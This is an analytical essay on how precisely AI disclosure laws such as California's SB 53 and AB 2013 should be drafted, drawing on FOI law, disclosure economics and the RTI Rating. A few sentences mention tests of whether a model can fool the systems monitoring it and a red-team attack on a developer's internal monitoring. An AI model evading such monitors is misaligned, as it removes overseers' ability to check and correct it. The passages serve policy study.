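# Drafting mandatory AI disclosure rules: does detailed legal text produce more transparency?

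## What a disclosure law contains and how openness is measured

A disclosure law requires a public agency or a company to give information to the public or to a regulator. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) recounts how, in 1906, the US Congress required food companies to label their ingredients accurately. In 1933 and 1934 Congress required companies that sell stock to the public to report their officers, earnings and liabilities, and in 1966 it gave people a right to federal agencies' records. Since 2025 several governments have applied disclosure laws to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the main American example.

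Drafters of a disclosure law must decide how precise to make its wording. A clause can require a company to report an accident "promptly" or within 15 days. It can require a general account of safety practices or a numbered list of facts. Precise wording seems safer because it leaves less room for evasion, but whether it makes companies disclose more in practice is an empirical question. That question is hard to answer, partly because "detail" and "openness" can each mean several things.

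### Laws that work on request and laws that do not

Under freedom of information (FOI) laws, a person writes to a public body describing the records they want, and the body must either release them or give a lawful ground for refusing. The OECD's *Protecting and promoting the right to access information* draws on a 2020 survey that 51 countries answered. Anyone may file a request in 82% of the OECD members that responded.

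Other laws require proactive disclosure, meaning the company or agency must publish or file the information without being asked. Securities filings, nutrition labels and the safety documents that AI developers now publish all work this way. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) distinguish these laws from right-to-know laws by their purpose. The government requires organisations to disclose standardised facts to reduce a particular risk, and relies on buyers, investors or neighbours to act on that information.

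Laws can combine disclosure on request with proactive disclosure. Most FOI laws also require some proactive disclosure, and the US Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to post any released record that people have requested three or more times. SB 53 also combines the two but gives the public less access. Developers report safety incidents to a state office, and the law exempts those reports from California's FOI statute.

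For a drafter, the important difference is who chooses the content. Requesters choose it under an FOI law, so the drafter can set exact deadlines and fees but can specify little about subject matter. The drafter of a proactive law has to name the subject matter in advance, even though the technology may have changed by the time the first reports arrive. FOI requesters also get records that officials wrote for their own purposes, whereas a company writes its safety report for publication, presumably with lawyers' help.

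### The six parts of a disclosure law

Both kinds of law have to settle the same six matters. GovInfo, the US government's document service, publishes the text of the Freedom of Information Act, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces SB 53 in an online archive of AI laws. The two laws settle these matters as follows.

| Part | Freedom of Information Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
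| Coverage: who and what falls under the law | Each federal agency | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Required content: what they owe | Records that the requester "reasonably describes" | A safety framework on ten topics, and a report with each new model |
| Exemptions: what they may withhold | Matters of national security, privacy, trade secrets and other listed interests | Redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
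| Procedures and deadlines | 20 working days to decide on a request | 15 days to report a critical safety incident |
| Verification: how outsiders can check | A judge may inspect the withheld records in private | No routine check; protection for whistleblowers |
| Enforcement: what follows a breach | A court can order release and award legal costs to a requester who wins | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek |

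Verification is the means of detecting a breach, and enforcement is the consequence of one. A law can have heavy penalties but no way of finding out when they are due. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California requires companies to keep to their own commitments but has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to learn whether they do. ARI is an advocacy group and was arguing against copying the law nationally, but the law's text supports the criticism, since no clause provides for a regular audit. An FOI requester is better placed because a judge looks at the matter afresh, can read the disputed pages, and puts the burden of justification on the agency.

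FOI enforcement may still work poorly. Every country in the OECD's survey has at least one route of appeal against a refusal, but the OECD finds that sanctions for non-compliance remain rare.

### What "detail" can mean

People who call a disclosure law detailed may have content, procedure or exemptions in mind.

A disclosure law is detailed about content when it lists exactly what the discloser must report. SB 53 does this in some passages but not in others. The report that accompanies a new model must give the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, among other fixed items, and a reader can check for each one. But the safety framework must describe how the developer "approaches" such matters as setting thresholds for catastrophic risk, and a developer could try to satisfy that with one paragraph or with fifty pages.

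Detail about procedure means exact days, fees and formats. The Freedom of Information Act is again a mixture. Agencies must make records "promptly available", which fixes nothing, but they have 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and most non-commercial requesters get two hours of searching and a hundred pages of copies free. An agency that misses its deadline generally loses the right to charge for the search. (The 20 days run to the decision. They do not run to the delivery of the records, so an agency can meet its one exact deadline and leave the requester waiting.)

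A long list of exemptions makes a disclosure law longer and more specific, but it may well make the law weaker, because each exemption adds a lawful reason to withhold information. More detail does not always have this effect. If a drafter replaces the phrase "confidential business information" with twelve named categories, companies can withhold more only if those categories together cover more than the old phrase did. Some detailed provisions also limit secrecy. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe the character of the redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full version for five years.

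Even when a law lists exactly what must be disclosed, disclosers can shift to whatever the list leaves out. According to Fung and Weil's 2004 paper, manufacturers reduced their overall releases of harmful chemicals after toxic pollution reporting began, though some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic ones.

### Four measures of openness

Legal strength is how demanding a law's text is. Openness in practice is the information people get, and researchers can measure it in four ways.

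The simplest measure of openness is arrival: whether the requester received any records, or whether the company published the document at all. Researchers can count it as the share of requests answered or duties met. Speed is the number of days from the request, or from the event that triggers a duty, to the release. Informativeness is how much a competent reader learns, which depends on whether the material is complete, specific, accurate and comparable with what others disclose. Scoring it takes judgment, so studies often measure only arrival and speed. Use is whether anybody reads, understands and acts on the material.

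A disclosure can easily score well on one measure and badly on another. An agency that sends a fully blacked-out page within three days does very well on speed, and a careless count would credit it with arrival too. Under SB 53, a developer below the $500 million revenue line can meet its duty to report on a new model with a timely report that contains almost nothing about the model's dangers. The report needs only a web address, a means of contact, a release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on them.

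Many laws fail on informativeness and use. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen American and international policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. They explain this with an "action cycle", in which users have to notice the new information, understand it and change what they do, and disclosers then have to notice that change and respond.

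The 2004 paper describes one case in which the cycle was completed and one in which it wasn't. Since 1997, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, hygiene improved and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell. State laws on the disclosure of medical errors were ineffective, though they addressed a far larger problem. The US Institute of Medicine had estimated in 1999 that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Few people are present when an error happens, and it can take an expert investigation to tell one from an unavoidable complication. Most patients also ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead.

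AI safety reports resemble the hospital case more than the restaurant one. The facts are technical and disputed, and hardly anyone consults a risk assessment before opening a chatbot. The reports' likely users are outside researchers, journalists and officials. Disclosure can still work because, as Weil and colleagues point out, third parties can explain complex information or act on it through politics. But page views and changed purchases would be poor measures of use.

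### The selection problem

It is hard to tell whether detailed laws produce openness by comparing places that have them with places that do not, because places do not adopt laws at random.

Suppose ten counties each have their own FOI law. In five of them, voters and officials like openness, and county offices answer 80 of every 100 requests. In the other five, offices answer 40. The legal text affects neither rate. Four of the open counties and one of the closed ones write a fixed 20-day deadline into their law. A researcher comparing counties with and without the deadline would find that those with it answer an average of 72 requests in 100, while those without it answer 48. The deadline contributes nothing to this 24-point gap, which arises because counties that like openness answer more requests and are also more likely to adopt a deadline.

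More data would not help, because with a thousand counties in the same proportions, the gap would be just as wide and would only look more certain. Adjusting for wealth or party politics helps only to the extent that they are proxies for the attitude that drives both the drafting and the behaviour.

The bias can also run the other way. Congress passed the 1906 food law after journalists described filthy meatpacking plants, and the securities laws after the crash of 1929. If legislators save their strictest text for the worst offenders, strict text will look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. Bargaining further complicates the comparison. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2002), an earlier paper under the same main title, describes disclosure policies as compromises from the start, in conflict with secrecy, privacy and powerful interests. A law's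 wording therefore depends partly on how hard the disclosers fought it.

Researchers can avoid this problem when something other than local attitudes determines who faces which rule, such as a coin toss or a size threshold. The effect of the AI laws is not easy to isolate. The California legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, so a framework on a large developer's website in 2026 is weak evidence that the law caused the developer to publish it.

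### How the question reached AI

California adopted mandatory disclosure after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Among other things, that bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's veto statement called for an approach based on more empirical analysis, which led to a working group headed by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes.

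*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June, endorses no particular bill but recommends that government require AI companies to publish information about their systems, under clear standards that policymakers develop. As evidence that voluntary reporting had fallen short, it cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 large developers on what they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Developers that release their model weights disclosed more on average than those that do not. The index scores public disclosure from reports that the developers themselves submitted, so it measures whether information was published and, to some extent, how informative it was, but gives little indication of whether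 anyone used it.

The rest of the case is historical. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed those harms. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues think frontier developers are in a similar position because they know more than anyone else about their models' capabilities and risks.

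These cases show that a company with private knowledge of a danger may hide it for decades. They are weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm, because they come from industries where concealment is known to have ended badly. Tobacco even had a limited mandate. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a single line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this warning in place of something stronger. The mandate's content mattered at least as much as its existence. Bommasani and colleagues themselves conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that government should pair it with independent checks, an approach they call "trust but verify".

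They also answer the standard objections. On security, they would publish general information about risks but tell those who can fix a specific vulnerability about it first. On trade secrets, they would publish what competitors already know and send more sensitive material only to government. On cost, they note that companies already produce much of the information for internal use. These answers rest on their broader, strongly held belief that the industry's norms are so immature that companies can become more open with little or no harm to other values. The low index scores are consistent with that belief but don't prove it.

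In the United States, a disclosure mandate can violate the constitutional protection of free speech, and courts are more likely to uphold one that requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. This seems likely to push American drafters towards lists of facts and away from open-ended accounts of a company's judgment, regardless of which would produce more openness.

How exact an AI law can usefully be is less clear. Bommasani and colleagues cite building codes, which specify the height of a stair to the half inch without preventing people from building homes. Builders agree on how to measure a stair, but Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Weil and colleagues warned in 2013 that mandatory disclosure may be the wrong tool where people haven't agreed on metrics.

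Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as most California bills from the previous year do (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The legislature made disclosure compulsory on the grounds that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice, including how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be.

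## Theory: why agencies and companies disclose or withhold, and what detail could change

More exact wording in a disclosure law can change behaviour only if it changes what an agency or company stands to gain or lose by disclosing. A simple decision rule sets out the terms. An organisation discloses a piece of information when

C < pF + R

Here C is the cost of disclosing, F is the penalty for withholding, and p is the chance that an authority catches the organisation and makes it pay, so the expected penalty is pF. R is the gain in reputation or business from disclosing. C includes staff time and legal review, but for a company the larger part may be lawsuits and the loss of secrets to rivals. R can be negative, because a company that publishes a bad test result may lose customers.

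### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A frontier developer has a yearly turnover of $20 billion. Publishing a full safety report would cost it $20 million, mostly because competitors would learn from it. For the moment, R is zero.

If the law sets a fine of $1 million, the developer will withhold the report even when the authority catches every breach (p = 1), because it pays $1 million to save $20 million. If the fine is instead 3% of turnover, which is $600 million, the developer will disclose once p × $600 million exceeds $20 million. That requires p to be above about 3.3%, or one chance in thirty. A small enforcement office could probably catch that share of breaches.

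A low fine can still add up if the law counts breaches separately. At $1 million for each missing item, a report that omits 21 required items costs the developer $21 million at p = 1, which is just enough to deter the omission. A numbered list lets a prosecutor count the breaches, so this kind of detail can raise F as well as clarify the duty.

Adding R changes the answer a great deal. The developer now discloses when p is greater than (C − R)/F, which gives these thresholds:

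| Gain or loss from disclosing (R) | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $40 million | Never discloses | Discloses if p is above 10% |
| Zero | Never discloses | Discloses if p is above 3.3% |
| Gain of $15 million | Never discloses | Discloses if p is above 0.8% |
| Gain of $19.5 million | Discloses if p is above 50% | Discloses if p is above 0.08% |
| Gain of $25 million | Discloses without any fine | Discloses without any fine |

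The small fine would get a developer to publish only if it was almost willing to do so anyway. The large fine would also work on a developer whose results are bad enough to lose it $40 million of business, and those are the results the public most needs to see.

### What the decision rule leaves out

Disclosure is usually a matter of degree. The developer with the $20 million report could instead publish a five-page summary for $1 million and have its lawyers argue that the summary complies. If they would probably win, the developer faces almost no risk of a penalty, so even the threat of a $600 million fine would get the public only the summary. The strength of the lawyers' argument depends on the wording of the law, so for a drafter, partial disclosure is probably the most important omission.

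The rule also treats an organisation as if it were one person. An official who refuses an FOI request doesn't pay the fine out of their own salary, and an engineer who wants to publish a test result may not outrank the lawyer who objects.

Many organisations obey laws whose penalties they could easily afford because their staff regard compliance as part of the job, so the rule predicts too much withholding in these cases. It predicts too little withholding where a company can change the rule's terms, for example by lobbying for a lower F before the law passes or by never running the test whose result it would have to publish.

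### How silence can force disclosure without a law

R depends partly on what outsiders conclude from silence. If customers treat silence as an admission, a company may publish even poor results when no law requires it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived this from a model of a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity he sells. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. In the model, communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In equilibrium, where neither side would do better by changing course, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by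 disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same conclusion that year in a paper on warranties.

Economists call this process unravelling. In an invented example, four developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know all four ran it, and each developer earns in proportion to the score buyers believe it has. If all four stay silent, buyers credit each with the average, 60, so the developer with 90 publishes. The three silent developers now average 50, so the one with 70 publishes too. The last two average 40, so the one with 50 publishes, and buyers can infer that the remaining developer did badly.

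Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the evidence from health care, education and finance and found that unravelling often does not occur. If markets usually did unravel, disclosure laws would be almost redundant.

One reason is cost. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, only those with sufficiently good news disclose. Suppose that publishing costs each of the four developers the equivalent of 15 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, since 75 beats the 60 it would get by staying silent, and so does the one with 70, since 55 beats 50. The developer with 50 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 35 and silence gives it 40. The weakest developer stays silent too, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. The information a law could add is therefore mostly about the worst developers.

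Sellers can also stay silent about bad news when outsiders don't know whether they have any news at all, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each of the four quality levels (90, 70, 50 and 30), and only one of each pair has run the test. Publishing is free again. The developers that scored 90 and 70 publish. The silent group then consists of the four developers that never tested, whose average quality is 60, and the two that scored 50 and 30. The average of all six is about 53, so the developer that scored 50 gains by staying silent, because outsiders can't tell it from those that never tested.

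A simple clause could address this second failure by requiring each developer to state which tests it ran and which it did not. Developers would then have to lie to pass off a bad result as a missing one, so readers would again have reason to suspect that an undisclosed result was bad. Because the clause would work partly through readers' inferences, it would depend less than most on the size of the fine.

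Competition can also stop unravelling. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that with certain mixes of customer tastes, a company may withhold information about quality even when disclosure is free and its product is good. Better-informed customers switch between products more readily, so companies compete harder on price and may all earn less.

Frontier AI may not meet a more basic condition of Milgrom's model, that the buyer cares about the quality the salesman conceals. Catastrophic risks fall largely on people who never bought the product, and a customer who wants help with programming has little reason to pay less for a model because it might help a stranger build a weapon. Milgrom also assumes that the salesman cannot lie, but outsiders can check few of a developer's claims about its own safety tests. Governments, large business customers and investors may be more sceptical than ordinary users,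 but market pressure alone seems unlikely to make developers disclose their worst results.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers who make disclosure compulsory must decide how to describe what companies have to do. Legal theorists call a command a rule if the lawmaker fixes its content in advance, and a standard if a judge or regulator supplies the content after people have acted. For example, "report within 15 days" is a rule, and "report promptly" is a standard.

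Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more later because each company has to predict how the words will be interpreted and each judge has to decide what they mean. When people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

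A rule is therefore most worth writing when the same question comes up often, because the lawmaker answers it once and nobody else has to work it out again. Deadlines for FOI requests fit that description well, but the content of frontier safety reports fits it less well, since few companies write them and each new model raises new questions. However, standards are unusually hard to apply in this field. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, note that California's state government has little expertise in AI, so its lawyers would struggle to show that a technical report fell below a "reasonable" level.

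A standard can also let companies influence its meaning. If a court judges whether a report is adequate by comparing it with what other developers publish, all developers gain by publishing little.

Rules tend to cover both too much and too little. SB 53's computing threshold will cover some harmless models and miss a smaller one with a dangerous capability. A standard such as "models that pose serious risks" would in principle cover the right models, but a developer could argue that its model falls outside it.

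In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how finely a law separates different kinds of behaviour from when the lawmaker supplies that detail. A rule such as "report every incident" is fixed in advance but very simple, while a court applying a vague statute can build up intricate distinctions case by case. This matters for AI because a legislature can leave the detail to a regulator, who settles it after the statute passes but before companies have to comply. The European Commission did this in July 2025, when it issued a template for the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that also requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, prescribes no common format and assigns no agency to enforce it.

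Delegated detail is easier to correct than a statute, but it gives companies another chance to lobby and may never be written. A 2023 US executive order required developers to give the government "information, reports, or records" about powerful models, but did not specify what the reports had to contain. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observes that the order left such questions to future policy instruments.

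### How detail changes the chance of a penalty

In the decision rule, detail mainly affects p. An authority has to find a problem and then prove that it breaks the law, and exact wording helps mostly with the proof.

The hypothetical developer in the worked example discloses when p exceeds 3.3%. Suppose the authority has a 10% chance of finding an omission and, under vague wording, a 20% chance of then proving a breach. Then p is 2%, and the developer withholds. If exact wording raises the chance of proof to 80%, p becomes 8%, and the developer discloses. But if the authority has only a 2% chance of finding the omission, p cannot exceed 2% even with perfect wording. Because p is the product of the two chances, more detailed wording can't make up for a lack of inspection.

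The effect of detail should therefore vary with the type of duty. Anyone can see that a company has missed a publication date or left out a required heading. A false figure in a complete, on-time report is much harder to find, because an outsider would need access to the company's records.

American nutrition labels show that companies can comply with a detailed format while many of the numbers in it are wrong. Researchers have often held up the label, with its fixed format and exact quantities, as a model for AI. Shen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling to show how poorly the government checked it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped trying to verify labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to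 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. The 1994 sample is too old to show how accurate labels are now.

### What detail can make worse

Companies can see from an exact list what they may leave out. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give an example from the AI laws. Developers now use their most capable models internally to write code, generate training data and do AI research, sometimes before any public release. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what information about it developers should disclose or make public.

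To fill the gap, they propose asking developers, among other things, what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and whether models usually run unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Readers could compare the answers across companies and over time, whereas a developer could answer a general request to "describe internal use" with almost anything. This is a good argument for detail, although nobody has yet tried the questions as a legal requirement.

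The same proposal shows how quickly a list can become outdated. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that developers report scores on two tests of programming and research ability, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. They acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on such tests. Scores become less informative as models approach the maximum, and a statute that named either test could soon require every developer to publish nearly the same number.

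Lists also draw effort towards the items on them. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer rewards only those it can measure, effort moves to the measured tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing students for the test and less time encouraging their curiosity. By the same logic, if a law names six safety tests and a developer's safety team has time for eight, the team will probably do the six carefully and give the other two whatever time is left.

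Companies have responded to other lists in ways that fit this account. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who use private information to raise their ratings at the expense of consumers, and the manufacturers that may have switched to unlisted chemicals were doing something similar. In the odder case of sesame labels, Shen and colleagues write that companies reported sesame more often once they had to disclose it as an allergen, because they were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much. The Associated Press story they cite is headlined "New label law has unintended effect: Sesame in more foods", so some manufacturers may have changed the recipe as well as the label. People with a sesame allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

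AI developers could over-report as well. Shen and colleagues expect some to list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered, which would satisfy a law that punishes omissions. They also expect some to use categories such as "publicly available online content", which would satisfy a law that asks for a general description.

Publishing more detailed information can also reduce participation. Certifiers often publish only a "pass" even when they have measured an exact score, such as 73 out of 100. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) use a model to show that the public can learn more from a pass than from exact scores, because sellers of middling quality will apply for a pass but would not apply if the certifier published their score. Their model concerns voluntary certification, so it applies to a compulsory law only as far as companies can avoid the law, for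 instance by deciding for themselves that it doesn't cover them.

A drafter can address the gaps in a list by adding a general duty to report anything else of similar importance. But to enforce that duty, an authority would again have to prove a breach of vague wording. Companies also resist such clauses. When California's legislature was considering AB 2013, lobbyists objected that the phrase "but not limited to" was too vague.

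### Public agencies and frontier developers compared

Much of the evidence on disclosure laws comes from public agencies, but C, p, F and R have different values for a frontier developer.

**Rivals and trade secrets.** A developer has competitors that could profit from reading its files, and an agency does not. An agency may hold other people's secrets, such as a drug company's application, but it loses no sales if they get out. Charnock and colleagues point out that details about internal models could reveal a new training run well before release, and that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could push competitors to speed up their own. They think developers can avoid most of this harm by publishing summaries, waiting a short time, or giving the sensitive parts only to regulators and trusted outsiders. If they are right, C is high for a fairly narrow set of facts.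 But the developer knows much better than the regulator which facts those are, and it has a reason to exaggerate.

**Liability.** Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, name four things that can deter developers from reporting safety information: loss of intellectual property, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors won't report too. An agency's records can also lead to lawsuits, but public funds usually pay the damages, and officials probably worry more about embarrassment and political trouble. For developers, Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability arising from its reports. This lowers C, which can be as effective as raising F. It may also weaken the claims of people who suffer harm, so a legislature has to decide how much of their compensation to give up in exchange for information.

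A fine on an agency mostly moves public money from one account to another, and the officials who withheld the record lose nothing directly. That may help explain why FOI laws rely on court orders and awards of legal costs. A fine on a company comes out of the profits of its owners, who can replace the managers. A large fine should therefore affect a developer more than an agency, and we can learn little from studies of FOI about how a company would respond to one.

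A developer can avoid creating a record more easily than an agency can. Agency officials who fear exposure can telephone instead of writing, but an agency that kept no files could hardly pay benefits or defend its decisions in court. A developer, however, may be free to skip a test for dangerous capabilities. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

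In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) considers whether sellers who must pay for tests run too few or too many. For AI, the answer probably depends on the test. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks and say that reporting results on them is standard practice at major releases. Developers also have engineering and marketing reasons to continue. The tests most at risk of being dropped are those with no commercial use, such as tests of whether a model can fool the systems that monitor it. A disclosure law that requires companies to publish results but not to run the tests could lead them to run fewer of these.

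**Rewards.** An official who releases a record promptly rarely gets more than a thank-you letter, and one who releases an embarrassing record may be punished informally. Developers, by contrast, can gain customers, investors and the goodwill of regulators. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer may improve and publicise its practices to look "best in class" beside its competitors. A developer may also get useful help from outsiders. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which the company could then fix.

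These rewards go mainly to developers with something good to report. A mandate can make them fairer, since a developer that admits a problem suffers less if its competitors have to answer the same question. A common, exact format works better for this than a general duty to be open, because it prevents competitors from answering an easier question. Kolt and colleagues suggest another incentive, sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own.

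**Checking by competitors.** Companies have a reason to expose each other, whereas agencies seldom have a reason to dispute each other's responses to FOI requests. The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets competitors sue over deceptive claims, and the juice company POM Wonderful used it to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. AI developers employ people who could recognise an implausible claim in a competitor's report, and their scrutiny might raise p at no public expense. But developers might also prefer to leave each other alone, since each has its own report to defend.

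**Power over the rules.** Dranove and Jin cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's argument that disclosure mandates are hard to enact because their benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while their costs fall on a few highly motivated sellers. AB 2013 changed as he would have predicted. According to Shen and colleagues, the bill first required "a description" of training data, but the legislature changed this to "a high-level summary" after objections about feasibility and trade secrets. It also let developers give general ranges for the number of data points, added exceptions, and narrowed the bill from AI systems in general to generative ones.

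Agencies lobby too, often from inside the government that writes the law. But an agency generally can't claim that a disclosure law violates its own right to free speech, as xAI did when it sued to block AB 2013. Developers therefore have more ways to weaken a law than agencies do, and more to lose if the law survives and the fines are large. But not all the differences in incentives make developers more secretive than agencies.

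### When disclosure invites a larger lawsuit

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies behind laws on training data: legislators assume that the required facts serve the law's purpose, that companies will comply accurately, and that disclosure will change what companies do. The first assumption can fail even when a law is quite specific. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book needs a yes-or-no answer about that book, and no current law requires one. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include any copyrighted material.

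Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally decide not to comply with AB 2013, which is the most direct challenge to disclosure laws with small penalties. AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own, so they expect California to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect the penalty. But a developer that describes its training data fully may give copyright owners or privacy lawyers the evidence they need.

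Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a full description raises the chance of losing a $500 million copyright case by one percentage point, which adds an expected cost of $5 million. A thousand proven violations at $2,500 each would cost $2.5 million, so the developer would still withhold at p = 1.

Shen and colleagues themselves report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements when the law took effect, although this argument alone implies that large developers would ignore it. OpenAI's statement was short and general, and Google used one brief statement for products from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's was the most detailed and attempted to cover every item the law lists. Google even acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and some personal information, the sort of admission that the argument predicts a company will avoid.

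The argument better predicts how informative a disclosure will be. Google's admission covers so much material that no particular author can learn anything from it, and it probably adds little to the risk of a lawsuit. A company that posts such a statement arguably satisfies the law, keeps its reputation for compliance and reveals almost nothing. In the decision rule, this kind of disclosure has a very low C. Shen and colleagues also anticipate this when they discuss documents that technically comply but have little value.

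The short statements may have causes other than fear of liability. The legislature had reduced the duty to a high-level summary, so a developer with nothing to fear from copyright law might have written the same few paragraphs to save effort or protect trade secrets. Anthropic's fuller statement shows that companies facing the same text and the same small penalty can respond differently. Three statements are too few to separate these causes, and Shen and colleagues have no evidence of what the companies' lawyers advised.

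Silence may also give less protection than the argument implies. Courts can order disclosure under the Unfair Competition Law, so paying a fine may not end the matter. Copyright owners who have already sued can obtain evidence through the court, and Shen and colleagues mention a case against OpenAI in which the judge let the plaintiffs inspect training data. Silence is most useful against people who don't yet know they have a claim. If courts finally decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission, the part of C that comes from copyright will largely disappear without any change to the disclosure law.

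A list of training data may reveal a wrong already done to identifiable people, but a report that a model failed a safety test usually does not, because nobody may have been harmed yet. If harm does follow, the report could help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew of the danger, so a cautious lawyer might still recommend vague wording. A fine based on turnover could outweigh that risk, but only if the law is exact enough for a court to find vague wording in breach.

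## Comparing the strength of FOI laws with practice across countries

About 140 countries now have an FOI law, so researchers can check whether the countries with the most demanding laws are also the most open. They need separate scores for the text of each law and for practice. The best-known score for text is the Global Right to Information (RTI) Rating. Two advocacy groups, the Centre for Law and Democracy in Canada and Access Info Europe in Spain, published the first full set of ratings in 2011.

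### How the RTI Rating scores a law

The Centre for Law and Democracy's *RTI Rating Methodology* lists 61 indicators, most of them worth up to two points, in seven categories that add up to 150. Mendel (2013), in *RTI Rating Data Analysis Series*, describes how researchers from the two groups marked the laws, checked one another's countries blind and then asked local experts for comments. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *By Country* gave these scores for three countries in June 2026:

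| Category | Maximum | United States | Russia | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Scope | 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Requesting procedures | 30 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| Exceptions and refusals | 30 | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| Appeals | 30 | 14 | 26 | 3 |
| Sanctions and protections | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Promotional measures, such as training officials | 16 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 150 | 82 | 98 | 92 |
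| Rank among 142 countries | | 78 | 43 | 57 |

Individual indicators help explain the American total. A law can earn four points for covering the legislature and four for covering the courts. The US Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, so it could score at most 22 of the 30 points for scope. Under requesting procedures, a law can earn two points for a maximum response time of 20 working days or less, and the Act's deadline is exactly 20. Under appeals, 14 of the 30 points depend on having an independent body, such as an information commission, that hears complaints, whereas Americans mainly have to sue. None of the 61 indicators mentions fee-shifting, the Act's award of legal costs to a requester who wins.

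Laws earn the most points for detail under requesting procedures, where the indicators include exact numbers of days and at least 20 free pages. Time limits also count under appeals. A law can also lose points under scope for vague wording. The Centre for Law and Democracy gave one country's law zero out of eight for coverage of the executive branch because its definition was too vague to score.

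But detail alone doesn't earn a law a high score. Up to ten points depend on whether its exemptions stay within a list of accepted grounds, so a long, exact list of extra exemptions lowers the score. A law can also earn two points for telling officials to respond "as soon as possible", which is a standard rather than a rule. The total therefore measures how far a law favours requesters, and comparing totals with practice tests detail and generosity together. The AI laws mostly require proactive disclosure, which the Rating leaves out because countries often spread the rules on it over many statutes.

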